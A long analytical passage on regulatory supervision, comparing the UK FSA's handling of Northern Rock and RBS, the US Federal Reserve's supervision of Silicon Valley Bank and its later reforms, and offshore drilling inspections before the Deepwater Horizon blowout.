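Supervisors also made little use of the meetings they held. Pollock reports that the auditors found agendas for five meetings but a typed record of only part of one. The supervisors did not seem to understand that close and continuous supervision involved regularly reassessing the bank's risks. As the bank's business became riskier in 2006 and 2007, they recorded none of the new risks in the FSA's database, where an entry might have prompted senior staff to ask questions.

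Responsibility for supervising Northern Rock moved repeatedly. Until June 2006, the bank was supervised by a department that dealt mainly with insurance groups. It then went to a team whose only other firm was an insurance group, and it was not grouped with other banks until February 2007. Three successive heads of department were responsible for the bank, and none of them met its senior managers.

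The department that oversaw large banks had lost 20 staff in four years while its workload grew. The auditors feared that basic work on subjects such as liquidity had suffered. The FSA had also assumed that the Bank of England would never let a bank run out of cash in a crisis.

The auditors placed Northern Rock "at the extreme end of the spectrum" among the firms they compared, and said the FSA did not generally supervise high-impact firms the way it had supervised the bank. In a March 2008 press release, *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*, the FSA's head of internal audit supported the general risk-based approach and said the problem was mainly how staff had applied it.

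The ARROW system was partly to blame for the poor supervision of Northern Rock. The FSA did not require the supervisory team to include a financial analysis, and its rules then allowed a three-year gap between assessments even for a high-impact bank. Supervisors could have followed every procedure and still overlooked how the bank funded itself. The FSA's board said that an acceptable standard of supervision would not necessarily have changed the outcome. The board had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because by 2007 the bank could not have replaced its market funding quickly.

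### RBS and the limits of trust in management

RBS's supervisors were much more active than Northern Rock's. They held 511 meetings with the bank between January 2005 and its failure, including 119 close and continuous meetings. They assessed it on a two-year cycle and gave it risk mitigation programmes. The FSA's reviewers found that the team had clearly lapsed once, when it failed to establish the bank's exact capital position at the end of March 2008, but had otherwise generally followed the FSA's normal practices.

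RBS was a much larger and more complicated bank than Northern Rock, with 226,400 employees and a presence in more than 50 countries at the end of 2007. It had little capital for its size and relied heavily on short-term borrowing. In October 2007 it led a group of banks in buying the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. RBS had received only "two lever arch folders and a CD" of information from ABN AMRO that April, and it obtained little other non-public information. When the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, lenders rapidly lost confidence in RBS. The Bank of England began emergency lending to it on 7 October, and the government put in £45.5 billion of capital.

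The FSA's supervisors had noticed some of RBS's problems years earlier. In 2005 they identified the size, growth and concentration of its commercial property lending as a key risk. They considered capping the bank's commercial lending, but decided that growth targets and the risks that came with them were matters for its executives and board. This was consistent with the FSA's general philosophy that questioning a firm's strategy was not a supervisor's job.

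Supervisors asked for better stress tests, which estimate how a bank would fare in a severe downturn, instead of imposing a cap. They became concerned that RBS's managers were making little progress, but did not reconsider a cap. The FSA's reviewers thought they should have.

The FSA sent a draft of the 2005 letter to RBS's chief executive before it went to his board, as was common practice. He proposed changes, and the reviewers thought the FSA should have rejected two that it accepted. One of these may have made the FSA's concern about the bank's management of corporate lending seem less serious.

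By 2006 supervisors thought RBS had become more cooperative and had improved its controls. They gave it a regulatory dividend that year and another in 2007. The mitigation programme listed 42 issues in 2005 but only 16 in 2007, mainly because supervisors trusted the bank to handle more of them itself. The drop is therefore poor evidence that the bank had become safer.

Supervisors judged individual executives on similarly weak evidence. They tended to consider an executive helpful and competent if that person engaged well with the FSA's current priorities and seemed committed to a better relationship with it. The reviewers warned that this could give false reassurance.

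### Too little direct testing

The FSA concluded that its approach had depended too much on high-level risk assessments, with too little detailed review and direct testing. Supervisors relied on assurances from RBS's managers and board, and on its internal audit, compliance and risk management staff to find problems. In April 2007 an FSA panel decided that risk management was not a high priority for that year's assessment visits.

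With so few staff, supervisors could examine a control function in detail only when they had specific evidence of a problem. But some weaknesses come to light only in a detailed examination. Before the crisis began, the team learned of no serious control failure at RBS, so nothing prompted it to look more closely.

The effects were clearest at Global Banking and Markets, the fast-growing division that included RBS's investment bank. Supervisors met its managers, received quarterly reports from the bank's internal auditors and made periodic visits to its American business. FSA specialists studied the division's statistical models of trading risk. But the FSA did little fundamental analysis of the assets those models covered before August 2007. Supervisors missed significant flaws in the division's risk reports, stress tests and procedures for checking prices. The division later made large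 losses on some of its holdings, such as securities backed by mortgages and other loans.

The FSA had assigned very few people to this work. In early 2005 the team supervising RBS had seven members. In 2006 the FSA adopted a policy of "fewer, better staff", and in February 2007 it merged the RBS and Barclays teams under one manager. If the combined team divided its time equally, the equivalent of 4.5 people were supervising RBS by October 2007, when it completed the ABN AMRO takeover. One person covered the investment banking activities of both banks. That person left in September 2007, and the FSA did not appoint a replacement until the end of April 2008.

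Other priorities took up much of the remaining time. Supervisors had to review documents and make visits to meet a succession of deadlines in the FSA's programme on treating customers fairly. Specialists spent much of 2006 and 2007 approving banks' models for calculating capital requirements under Basel II, a new set of international rules. A bank the size of RBS could have more than a hundred asset categories and models to review. The FSA later concluded that this work had made no significant contribution to the strength of any major bank in the crisis.

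The reviewers thought the FSA should have set aside its usual method when RBS took over ABN AMRO, but the existing team had to handle the deal alongside the 2007 assessment. RBS did not need the FSA's approval for the deal, and supervisors had no defined approach to takeovers. Their letter to the board, sent just after the deal closed, explicitly excluded the risks of the takeover. They planned to assess these in the second half of 2008, but the crisis intervened.

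### Late scores and an inattentive board

ARROW scores were meant to direct supervisors to risky firms, but they changed late. In February 2008 the FSA still scored RBS at the lower end of medium-high for probability. It rated none of the largest UK banks high until May 2008, eight months after the run on Northern Rock. The delay was partly because supervisors became worried about RBS before they changed its formal score. They had put it on the FSA's watchlist in November 2007, at first because ABN AMRO would be difficult to absorb.

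The FSA's board paid little attention to bank safety before the crisis. From January 2006 to July 2007, only one of the 61 major topics it discussed concerned the financial soundness of banks, as did only one of the 110 items the chief executive reported to it. In November 2005 the board's risk committee discussed six issues in detail, including consumers' financial skills and the danger that terrorism or avian flu posed to markets, but not bank failures.

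The minutes did not record everything that directors said, and some directors remembered discussing risks to the banking system informally. Like most other authorities at the time, they had thought these risks were manageable. The same assumption affected the ARROW scores. ARROW helped supervisors record their judgements consistently, but it could not correct a mistake that almost everyone shared.

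The two failures therefore call for different remedies. At Northern Rock, FSA managers could have insisted on the missing meetings, records and mitigation programme without changing ARROW. At RBS, supervisors held hundreds of meetings and still learned too little, partly because they relied on the bank's own account of its controls. Holding them more strictly to ARROW would have made little difference.

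The FSA also could not easily punish anyone at RBS afterwards. Its enforcement lawyers found that they could bring a case over a poor commercial decision only if the process behind it was clearly deficient or the decision itself was plainly unreasonable. They thought a case over RBS's research into ABN AMRO had a minimal chance of success, because no code specified how much research a bank must do before a takeover, and buyers in hostile bids usually did little. A regulator that leaves such decisions to firms may therefore struggle to prevent or penalise bad ones.

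### Political pressure and weak capital rules

The FSA's senior managers had designed the system, but ministers encouraged light supervision. In May 2005 Gordon Brown, then the finance minister, promised "not just a light touch but a limited touch" in regulation. Two days later the prime minister, Tony Blair, expressed concern that heavy-handed supervision by the FSA was impeding business. The FSA's chairman, Callum McCarthy, defended the agency in a letter to Blair, pointing out that its team for HSBC had only six members. The FSA would later call that level of staffing severely deficient.

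The FSA argued in 2011 that tougher supervision before the crisis would almost certainly have drawn extensive complaints that it was damaging London's competitiveness. That is probably true, but it is only a partial excuse. The FSA's board had seen McCarthy's letter and raised no objection. The FSA also set its own requirements for bank liquidity, because there was no international standard, and could have tightened them without waiting for other countries. It had given liquidity a low priority, and both banks eventually needed emergency lending because they could not fund themselves.

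The FSA had less control over capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Regulators around the world had agreed on the capital rules and believed they were sophisticated. The FSA estimated that RBS's main capital ratio at the end of 2007 would have been about 2% under Basel III, the stricter rules that followed the crisis. Those rules would have required at least 9.5% in normal economic conditions and limited dividends at any bank that fell short. According to the FSA, the Basel III rules would have prevented RBS from bidding for ABN AMRO.

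An examiner checking compliance with a good capital rule could therefore have stopped a takeover that risk-focused supervisors left to the bank's board. But an examiner checking only compliance with the rules then in force would have had little basis for stopping it.

### The four-country comparison

If too little direct testing explained the UK's failures, countries with more of it should have done better. *The Turner Review*, a March 2009 study of the crisis by the FSA's new chairman, Adair Turner, compared supervision in four countries.

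The United States had the most visible examiners. At a bank of Citibank's size, the OCC alone had more than 30 staff on site at any time, and US examiners checked procedures down to individual loan files. Even after its planned reforms, the FSA expected to have only 10 to 20 people for a major bank, none of them permanently on site. Spain's approach was also intensive and in some ways more rule-based than the UK's. Canada was closer to the UK, with less direct testing and far fewer supervisors per bank.

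| Style of supervision | Badly affected by March 2009 | Less affected by March 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| More intensive | United States | Spain |
| Less intensive | United Kingdom | Canada |

Turner concluded that supervisory style was not clearly related to success, and that the UK did not need to copy American bank examination. He thought success was more likely explained by specific rules. Spain, for example, made banks set aside reserves in good years for losses in bad ones, and Canada required insurance on mortgages with small deposits and limited banks' borrowing relative to their capital.

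Evidence from four countries in one crisis cannot settle the question, and Turner was running a regulator whose style was being criticised. His grouping also soon became out of date, because in 2012 Spain had to borrow from other eurozone countries to rescue some of its banks. Moving Spain out of the successful group does little to support the case for intensive supervision, since it leaves Canada, which had a lighter approach, as the one clear success.

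The comparison is nevertheless compatible with the FSA's later criticism of its work at RBS. Direct testing might have shown supervisors how weak some of the bank's controls were, but to protect the bank they would also have had to limit its lending or challenge the takeover. In 2005 they recognised the danger in its property lending without extra testing, but left the decision to the bank.

### The move to intensive supervision

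The FSA announced its first reforms in March 2008, with the Northern Rock audit. It promised a minimum number of supervisors for every high-impact firm and a group of specialists to check regularly that supervisors were following procedures. It planned to hire 280 people and cut the maximum gap between full assessments from three years to two. The board still supported the FSA's basic philosophy, and many of the changes were meant to ensure that staff applied the existing system properly.

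By 2009 the FSA was describing a larger change it called intensive supervision. It had concentrated on whether a firm had suitable systems and processes. Supervisors would now also judge whether a firm's strategy and business model were sustainable, and compare it with similar firms to find those taking unusual risks. If a strategy seemed too dangerous, they would be more willing to demand more capital or intervene directly. When a bank proposed someone for an important post, they would assess the candidate's technical skills as well as honesty.

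The FSA also stopped giving regulatory dividends. In early 2010 it introduced a Core Prudential Programme for the UK's eight largest deposit-takers. Over a two-year cycle, supervisors and specialists examined each bank's business model, risk management, governance, capital and liquidity. They checked more of the information banks gave them, and sometimes sat in on board meetings to see whether directors challenged the executives.

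Supervisors had to complete this core work whatever a bank's current risk score, so banks with good scores could no longer avoid the examination most likely to show that those scores were wrong. This took far more staff than the old system. By June 2011 the RBS team had 23 members, and more than 50 supervisors and specialists had taken part in the bank's first review under the programme.

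## Silicon Valley Bank and the US changes that followed

American examiners found many of the weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) more than a year before it failed in March 2023, but they did not make the bank correct them in time. Michael Barr, who led supervision at the Federal Reserve when SVB failed, and Michelle Bowman, who succeeded him in 2025, have explained the failure differently, and Bowman has used her explanation to justify large changes in how examiners work.

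### How the bank failed

SVB was a Californian bank that served technology companies and the venture capital funds that invested in them. These customers had plenty of cash to deposit while interest rates were very low, and SVB's assets grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. The bank put most of the new money into long-dated bonds.

Bonds lose market value when interest rates rise. Suppose a bank pays $100 for a ten-year bond that pays $1.50 a year. If new ten-year bonds then pay 4%, the old one is worth about $80. The bank will still get its $100 back if it can wait ten years, but if it needs the cash sooner, it must sell at a loss.

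Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and SVB's customers began to withdraw money. Insurance covered deposits only up to $250,000, and 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured, according to *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026). Uninsured depositors who doubt a bank have good reason to withdraw their money before others do.

On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. Together, these sums were about 85% of the bank's deposits. California's bank regulator closed SVB on 10 March. In 2008, by comparison, Washington Mutual lost about $19 billion of deposits over 16 days.

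SVB's managers had measured both risks that sank the bank, and an examiner who checked only whether it had limits and stress tests would have found that it did. According to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review, SVB had breached its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, managers responded to a breach by changing their model's assumptions about deposits. They also removed hedges that would have protected the bank against rising rates. When SVB repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests later that year, they switched to less conservative assumptions.

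### Growth into a stricter group

Barr requested the review three days after SVB failed. Federal Reserve staff who had not directly supervised the bank wrote it in under seven weeks, with full access to the supervisory record. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) cautions that the staff had the benefit of hindsight and that a longer study might reach different conclusions.

The Federal Reserve groups most banks by size. SVB spent years in the regional group, for banks with $10 billion to $100 billion in assets. In February 2021 it moved to the group for larger banks, which face stricter rules and closer supervision. The dividing line between the two groups was $50 billion until 2018, and the reviewers estimated that raising it delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years.

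Examiners' scheduled hours on SVB fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, while the bank was growing. The pandemic was part of the reason. In June 2019 the Federal Reserve also introduced Bank Exams Tailored to Risk (BETR), a process that uses data to shift examiners' time from regional banks that look safe to those that look risky. The hours had begun to fall before then, so BETR cannot explain the whole decline.

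Examiners also looked only briefly at SVB's liquidity. Under what the Federal Reserve called "risk-focusing guidelines", they did lighter reviews where a risk seemed low or well managed. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, one person typically covered liquidity, interest-rate risk and the bank's investments. A standard measure of stable funding was also misleading, because it counted SVB's large uninsured accounts as core deposits.

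SVB had the best possible liquidity rating, so examiners reviewed the bank lightly and had little chance to discover that the rating was wrong. The Federal Reserve's 1996 method had always carried this risk.

SVB's new supervisory team was bigger and more experienced than the earlier one. The Federal Reserve had assigned about eight people to SVB and now approved 20, although only 15 were in place by December 2022. In August 2021 the new team began a liquidity examination with specialists from across the Federal Reserve. They found basic weaknesses in everything they reviewed: the stress tests, the limits on risk and the plan for raising emergency funds. SVB's practices fell short of guidance that applied to banks of every size, so the earlier team could have raised the same problems.

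### Ratings and open findings

By this time, the CAMEL rating had become CAMELS, with a sixth part for sensitivity to market risk, which includes interest-rate risk. The table shows SVB's main scores, where 1 is best.

| Date of rating | Management | Liquidity | Sensitivity to market risk | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five ratings, March 2017 to May 2021 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| August 2022 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

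In 2018, examiners began writing to SVB about its weak risk management. They kept its management score at 2 because the bank was performing well and the weaknesses had not yet caused losses. The reviewers called this a backward-looking perspective. SVB's holding company also received a 2 on the separate risk management score, which the Federal Reserve had introduced for cases like this.

Examiners also issued supervisory findings, which the Federal Reserve calls "matters requiring attention" or, for urgent problems, "matters requiring immediate attention". SVB had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve listed all 31, and the table groups them by subject, except for four about consumer protection.

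| Subject | Open findings, March 2023 |
|---|---|
| Information technology, data and security | 13 |
| Liquidity | 6 |
| Board, internal audit and the overall risk management programme | 3 |
| Lending and loan losses | 3 |
| Suppliers and other third parties | 2 |
| Money laundering and sanctions | 2 |
| Interest-rate risk | 1 |
| Trust services | 1 |

Examiners noticed weaknesses in how SVB managed interest-rate risk as early as their 2020 examination, but passed them on only as written advice or spoken observations. In October 2022, managers told examiners that the bank's interest income was about to fall, after earlier predicting that higher rates would increase it. Examiners issued their only finding on interest-rate risk the next month, telling SVB that its simulations were unreliable. They planned to lower the bank's market risk score to 3, but the bank failed before they did so.

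### Sixteen months without a correction

Examiners sent SVB the six liquidity findings in November 2021. The new team considered lowering the bank's governance rating at the same time. After discussions with colleagues in San Francisco and Washington, the team decided it did not yet have enough evidence, partly because the previous team had rated SVB satisfactory only months before. Staff in Washington let the team postpone the ratings by six months while it examined the bank's governance.

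That examination led to three urgent findings in May 2022: the board's oversight was inadequate, the risk management programme was ineffective and the internal auditors did not sufficiently challenge managers. Examiners lowered SVB's ratings in August. Under Federal Reserve policy, the new governance rating created a presumption that supervisors would take informal enforcement action. They began drafting a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement about what the bank must fix, but had not finished it when SVB failed.

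On 1 December 2022, the supervisory team warned senior officials about SVB in a memorandum on how the bank would cope with a recession. The memorandum identified liquidity as the bank's greatest exposure and reported that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year. The team wrote that SVB could suffer material losses if it had to sell securities to meet further withdrawals. SVB announced a material loss from selling securities 14 weeks later.

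Supervisors also failed to act on two breaches of specific rules. SVB repeatedly failed its stress tests. The reviewers considered this a violation of the Federal Reserve's liquidity regulation that should have led to an urgent finding, but supervisors accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as "operational". SVB also had no chief risk officer for much of 2022, which supervisors chose not to cite as a violation because the bank was looking for a replacement.

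A compliance-checking examiner would probably have recorded both breaches. A recorded violation would have given supervisors a reason to demand a correction without first agreeing on a lower rating, though it would not have replaced the deposits SVB lost. The reviewers thought supervisors could also have recommended enforcement action in mid-2022 to limit the bank's risk-taking while it repaired its controls.

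### Barr's explanation: weaker rules and less assertive supervisors

Barr's reviewers held SVB's managers and directors responsible for failing to manage its risks. They also concluded that the Federal Reserve had weakened its rules and become less assertive. In 2018 Congress relaxed the requirements for many large banks, and in 2019 the Federal Reserve adopted a "tailoring" rule to carry this out.

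The reviewers estimated that, under the older rules, SVB would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. It would also have had to deduct unrealised losses on some of its bonds, which would have reduced its reported capital by $1.9 billion. These requirements would have put pressure on the bank to act sooner. But the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* say that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure. SVB might also have limited its growth to avoid them.

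The evidence of less assertive supervision comes mainly from interviews. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before criticising them. In 2021 they told SVB to expect a memorandum of understanding about its information technology, then dropped the plan because they thought policymakers would not support it. The reviewers found no formal policy that required such caution and said its effect was hard to judge. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a blog post by bankregblog, describes these conclusions as the most interesting in the review but also "the most nebulous".

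Barr's explanation accounts better for the delays of 2021 and 2022 than for the earlier misjudgements. Examiners rated SVB's liquidity strong in March 2017, before the rules changed. That rating may have been fair when SVB was smaller, but examiners kept it for years as the bank and its uninsured deposits grew.

### Bowman's explanation: too much attention to process

Bowman argues that supervisors lost sight of material financial risks (those that could seriously damage a bank's finances). In *Modernizing financial regulation*, a 2026 speech, Bowman pointed to the dozens of open findings at SVB and concluded that "more findings do not equal better supervision". A witness had similarly argued, in testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), that examiners neither ranked their findings by importance nor directed them at the risks that caused the bank to fail. The witness also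 criticised examiners for not enforcing liquidity standards that they knew SVB was breaking.

The list of open findings gives this view some support, since 13 were about technology and security and only one was about interest-rate risk. Even the 2021 liquidity examination focused on how SVB managed its liquidity and treated the amount it held as a separate matter. The bank's directors often treated the findings as a compliance exercise.

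But several of the findings about process were warnings about financial risk. A badly designed stress test may look like a paperwork problem until depositors start withdrawing their money, and SVB's emergency funding plan proved inadequate in the bank's last days. Supervisors correctly identified the liquidity problems in November 2021 but did not enforce their findings.

Bowman's explanation does not fit the record on interest rates as well as it seems to. Examiners were concentrating on what they thought were the largest risks, and until late 2022 they wrongly considered interest rate risk immaterial, so they did not examine it thoroughly. An instruction to concentrate on material risks would not have corrected that mistake, and might have made it harder for an examiner who doubted that judgment to pursue the subject.

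The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that the supervisory approach for regional banks had not changed as SVB grew, that supervisors had handled its move to the supervisory group for larger banks poorly, and that they should have examined interest-rate risk more closely.

### The disputed 2026 review

Bowman commissioned another review from Starling, a consulting firm, and announced its initial findings in September 2026. Starling concluded that supervisory staff knew, or should have known, about SVB's vulnerabilities by March 2022. It blamed confusion about who could make decisions and a long-standing culture in which examiners felt safer doing nothing than risking a mistake. Barr's review had also described hesitation and unclear authority, so the two accounts differ mainly over the cause.

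Bowman said the 2018 law that relaxed requirements for large regional banks had not caused the delays. She also defended Randal Quarles, who was vice chair for supervision during the period when Barr's reviewers thought supervision had become less assertive. She argued that he left in October 2021, before the vulnerabilities were most apparent. This defence is weak because the rules and expectations changed before he left, and supervisors postponed SVB's downgrade only a month after he did.

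The Federal Reserve has not released Starling's full report, so outsiders cannot yet check how Starling separated the effects of culture from those of policy. According to Campbell (2026), the preliminary part mostly assesses three earlier government reviews. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, reported that Quarles had chaired a separate Starling study of supervision, published that April. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called Starling's SVB review "an embarrassing attempt to rewrite history". Critics had already asked the inspector general to investigate whether the review was a waste of public money, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

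### The new supervisory principles

In November 2025 the Federal Reserve published supervisory operating principles that it had sent to its staff in late October. Under these principles, examiners must prioritize material financial risks and avoid spending too much time on processes, procedures and documentation that do not threaten a bank's safety. The announcement (Federal Reserve, 2025) quoted Bowman as saying that the approach was "not about narrowing our focus" but about sharpening it.

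The principles restrict when examiners may issue formal findings. For lesser problems, examiners can make observations, which a bank does not have to act on. The Federal Reserve had abolished these in 2013, according to a memorandum by the law firm Simpson Thacher (2025). Examiners must also weigh each part of a bank's rating by its importance to that bank. When they rate a holding company, they must rely as far as possible on the work of the state or federal agency that supervises its bank, as the accounting firm KPMG (2025) notes.

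The principles also call for examiners to rely more on banks' internal auditors. This saves examiners from repeating good work, but it only works if they can tell which auditors are good. At SVB, examiners did not formally criticise internal audit until May 2022.

The emphasis of "risk-focused" examination has therefore changed. In 1996 the Federal Reserve directed examiners towards a bank's controls. The new principles still concentrate on large risks but make examiners more cautious about criticising a bank for its controls alone. According to FindKnowDo's *Fed Vice Chair Details Plan to Tailor Bank Regulation and Supervision*, Bowman has said that examiners will not neglect nonfinancial risks and will still issue findings about risk management where appropriate.

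The principles could have helped at SVB if they had led supervisors to press harder on the liquidity findings and drop some of the others. They could also have done harm, because examiners first raised SVB's interest-rate weaknesses in the same non-binding way that the principles now prescribe for problems that seem minor.

Barr, who remained on the Federal Reserve's board, criticised the changes on the day of their release. He warned of growing pressure to weaken supervision in ways that would make it harder for examiners to act before risks built up too far (Sweet, 2025). Banking trade groups welcomed the principles. Rob Nichols, the head of the American Bankers Association, said they would strengthen supervision while letting banks serve their customers better (*Fed releases new principles for bank supervision*, ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

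### Where the reforms stand

The Federal Reserve updated the principles in May 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) concludes that the new version refines and sometimes strengthens the original, especially on criticisms and enforcement, and on balance favours banks. The principles are instructions to staff, so the Federal Reserve could apply them immediately, without the public consultation a regulation usually requires. A future vice chair could probably reverse them just as quickly.

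Federal Reserve staff also reviewed existing findings. Bowman told Congress in June 2026 that many of them concerned deficiencies in procedure or documentation, according to Starling Insights' *US Fed's Bowman Testifies on Supervisory and Regulatory Priorities* (2026). Starling Insights is a publication of the firm Bowman had hired to investigate SVB. Bowman also said the Federal Reserve was overhauling the CAMELS ratings to replace subjective assessments with more objective measures. This would make ratings easier to compare and harder for a bank to dispute, but a measure can mislead when a bank is unusual, as the core deposit ratio did at SVB.

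Bowman has cut the division in Washington that oversees supervision by about 30%. After Starling's initial findings, the Federal Reserve required examination teams to report each month on any matter where they were unsure whether to act. This directly addresses the hesitation at SVB, but it will work only if senior officials respond. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Bowman announced a reorganisation of supervision into five regions, each with one leader, and plans to raise the asset thresholds for stricter standards. Having one leader per region could make it clearer who is in charge, but higher thresholds could again let a fast-growing bank spend longer under lighter supervision. *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Bowman was still describing the restructuring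 as under way in testimony published on 30 November.

The other two federal bank supervisors, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), have moved in the same direction, as Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Board Releases Memo Regarding Approach to Bank Supervision* notes. In October 2025 they proposed a joint rule that would tie the definition of an "unsafe or unsound practice" to material financial harm and limit the findings examiners could issue. The rule would bind examiners more firmly than the Federal Reserve's principles do and would be harder to undo.

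### Whether extra attention makes banks safer

Cutting supervisory staff would matter little if supervision had no effect on banks. The effect is hard to measure because supervisors spend the most time on large, complex and risky banks. Simply comparing heavily supervised banks with others could therefore make supervision look harmful, just as comparing hospital patients with people who stay at home could make hospitals look harmful.

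*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) addressed this problem by comparing banks across the Federal Reserve's 12 districts. Records of how supervisors spent their time showed that the largest banks in each district received more attention than their size, complexity and risk would predict. A bank with $40 billion in assets might be the largest in one district but only the eighth largest in another. The study matched the largest banks in each district with similar banks that ranked lower in their own districts, then compared their performance.

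The banks that received more attention held safer loans, were less volatile and suffered less in industry downturns, but did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits. In an earlier summary of the research, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016) reported that these banks' shares were also less risky but had correspondingly lower returns, so shareholders may have given up some return for the added safety.

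This is better evidence than the FSA's comparison of four countries, because the banks were similar and operated under the same national system. But the largest bank in a district may differ from its match in ways the data do not capture, such as its importance to the local economy. Some of the extra attention may also have come from supervisors spending less time on other banks. If so, the gap between the two groups would overstate what the Federal Reserve could gain by hiring more supervisors.

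The study measured how much attention banks received but did not compare methods of examination, so an hour spent reading loan files counted the same as an hour spent questioning a risk committee. The results give some reason to worry about large staff cuts but cannot show whether examiners following Bowman's principles would spend their remaining hours on the right work.

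## Checklists and inspector discretion outside banking

Bank supervisors choose which banks to watch most closely, so it is hard to measure the effect of their attention. Regulators in California and the Indian state of Gujarat have assigned some inspections at random, which makes the effects on workplace safety and pollution easier to measure. Some American states have also required factories to plan their own pollution cuts, and a researcher has compared those factories with others. For offshore drilling in the United States, the evidence is not experimental, but a national commission documented in detail how inspectors with a long checklist missed the dangers at a BP well that blew out in 2010.

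### The offshore checklist

Until 2010 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, regulated oil and gas operations in federal waters. By law, it had to inspect every facility once a year and make some unannounced visits. Its inspectors carried a list of "potential incidents of noncompliance", which restated the safety and environmental regulations as yes-or-no questions, as the agency's *Inspecting Offshore Facilities and Enforcing Federal Regulations* explains. By 2010 they could cite a company for more than 800 types of violation, according to the OCS Safety Oversight Board's *Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar* (2010), an internal review after the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

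Most of the questions concerned safety devices, such as sensors and valves that shut down equipment when something goes wrong. MMS officials reasoned that people would make mistakes and machines would wear out, but working safety devices would limit the consequences. The National Academies' *Current Inspection Program*, which describes the system soon after MMS revised its rules in 1988, traces many of the requirements for production platforms to a standard method the industry developed in the 1970s. Engineers worked out how each piece of equipment could fail, and for each failure they specified a sensor to shut the equipment down and usually an independent back-up. The method suited a national checklist because a heater or compressor fails in much the same ways on any platform.

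Inspectors relied mostly on company records, but they also chose some safety devices to test and watched the company's technician run the tests. One large operator in the Gulf of Mexico carried out 78,813 safety tests in a year, and MMS inspectors watched 9.3% of them. Inspectors also used more discretion than the checklist suggests. Under the MMS manual, they were supposed to check every applicable item at the annual inspection, but they sometimes checked only a selection, and the National Academies' committee could not work out how they chose. One item covered whether workers performed each operation "in a safe and workmanlike manner". Inspectors could use it to report any danger they recognised that appeared nowhere else on the list.

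Inspectors from the Minerals Management Service (MMS) issued a warning for a minor violation and could order the company to shut down the equipment involved for a serious one. The agency's *Guidelines to the National PINC List* required a supervisor's approval to close a whole facility unless the danger was imminent. Shutdowns were a much stronger penalty than fines. Many companies spent between $500,000 and $1 million a day to run a facility, while the maximum fine was $35,000 a day for each violation. In 2009 inspectors issued 2,298 citations, but MMS collected only $919,000 in civil penalties from the entire industry.

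### What the checklist missed at Macondo

On 20 April 2010 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was finishing work on BP's Macondo well, in about 5,000 feet of water off Louisiana. Oil and gas rushed up the well and exploded, killing 11 people. The well leaked for 87 days, causing the largest oil spill in US history, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Deepwater Horizon*.

The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling traced the blowout to cement at the bottom of the well that failed to seal out oil and gas. The crew ran a negative pressure test, which involves lowering the pressure inside the well and watching for anything flowing in. The test showed a leak, but BP's managers on the rig misinterpreted it. The table compares the Minerals Management Service (MMS) rules with what happened at the well.

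| Subject | What the rules required | What happened at Macondo |
|---|---|---|
| Cement at the bottom of the well | Cement had to reach at least 500 feet above any layer containing oil or gas. | BP's applications did not give the height of the top layer, so MMS could not properly check this. |
| Negative pressure test | Nothing. | The crew ran the test, and BP's managers misread the result. |
| Upper cement plug | The top of the plug had to be within 1,000 feet of the seabed, unless MMS approved an alternative that was at least as safe. | BP asked to put it about 3,000 feet down. MMS agreed in less than 90 minutes. |
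| Blowout preventer, the equipment on the seabed that should seal a well in an emergency | The company had to dismantle and inspect it every three to five years. | Some main components had last received certification in December 2000. |

The investigators called the lack of a rule on negative pressure tests the most notable gap. But BP ran the test anyway, so an inspector using a checklist to confirm that the test was done would have ticked "yes". A useful rule would have required BP to state in advance how it would run the test and what result would count as a failure. After the disaster, the agency began requiring companies to submit their test procedures and criteria with their drilling applications.

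MMS inspected the rig on 1 April 2010, less than three weeks before the explosion, but its inspection record did not mention that the blowout preventer's certification was overdue. The regulation requiring certification was in force, but the checklist had no item for it, and inspectors considered the checklist comprehensive. Anyone could have found the problem by comparing the certificate's date with the regulation. It is uncertain whether an up-to-date inspection would have made the preventer seal the well.

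The MMS rulebook also imposed some broad duties on companies. Their cement had to "properly control formation pressure and fluids", and they had to use the best available and safest technology to monitor their wells. An examiner could have used either duty to question BP's plans, but MMS staff told the investigators that the only cement requirement they routinely enforced was the numerical one, the 500 feet. As Black pointed out about financial regulators, putting a principle in the rulebook does not ensure that anyone examines a firm's judgement.

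### How far the rules had fallen behind

Most MMS regulations were the same for wells in shallow water and wells under a mile of water. Staff routinely granted exemptions, mainly from tests of blowout preventers, so that deepwater drilling could go ahead. They reviewed companies' predictions of hazards at shallow depths underground but not of conditions deeper down. At Macondo, Halliburton used foamed cement, and its stability became a major concern for the investigators. The rules did not mention it or require BP to report any cement tests.

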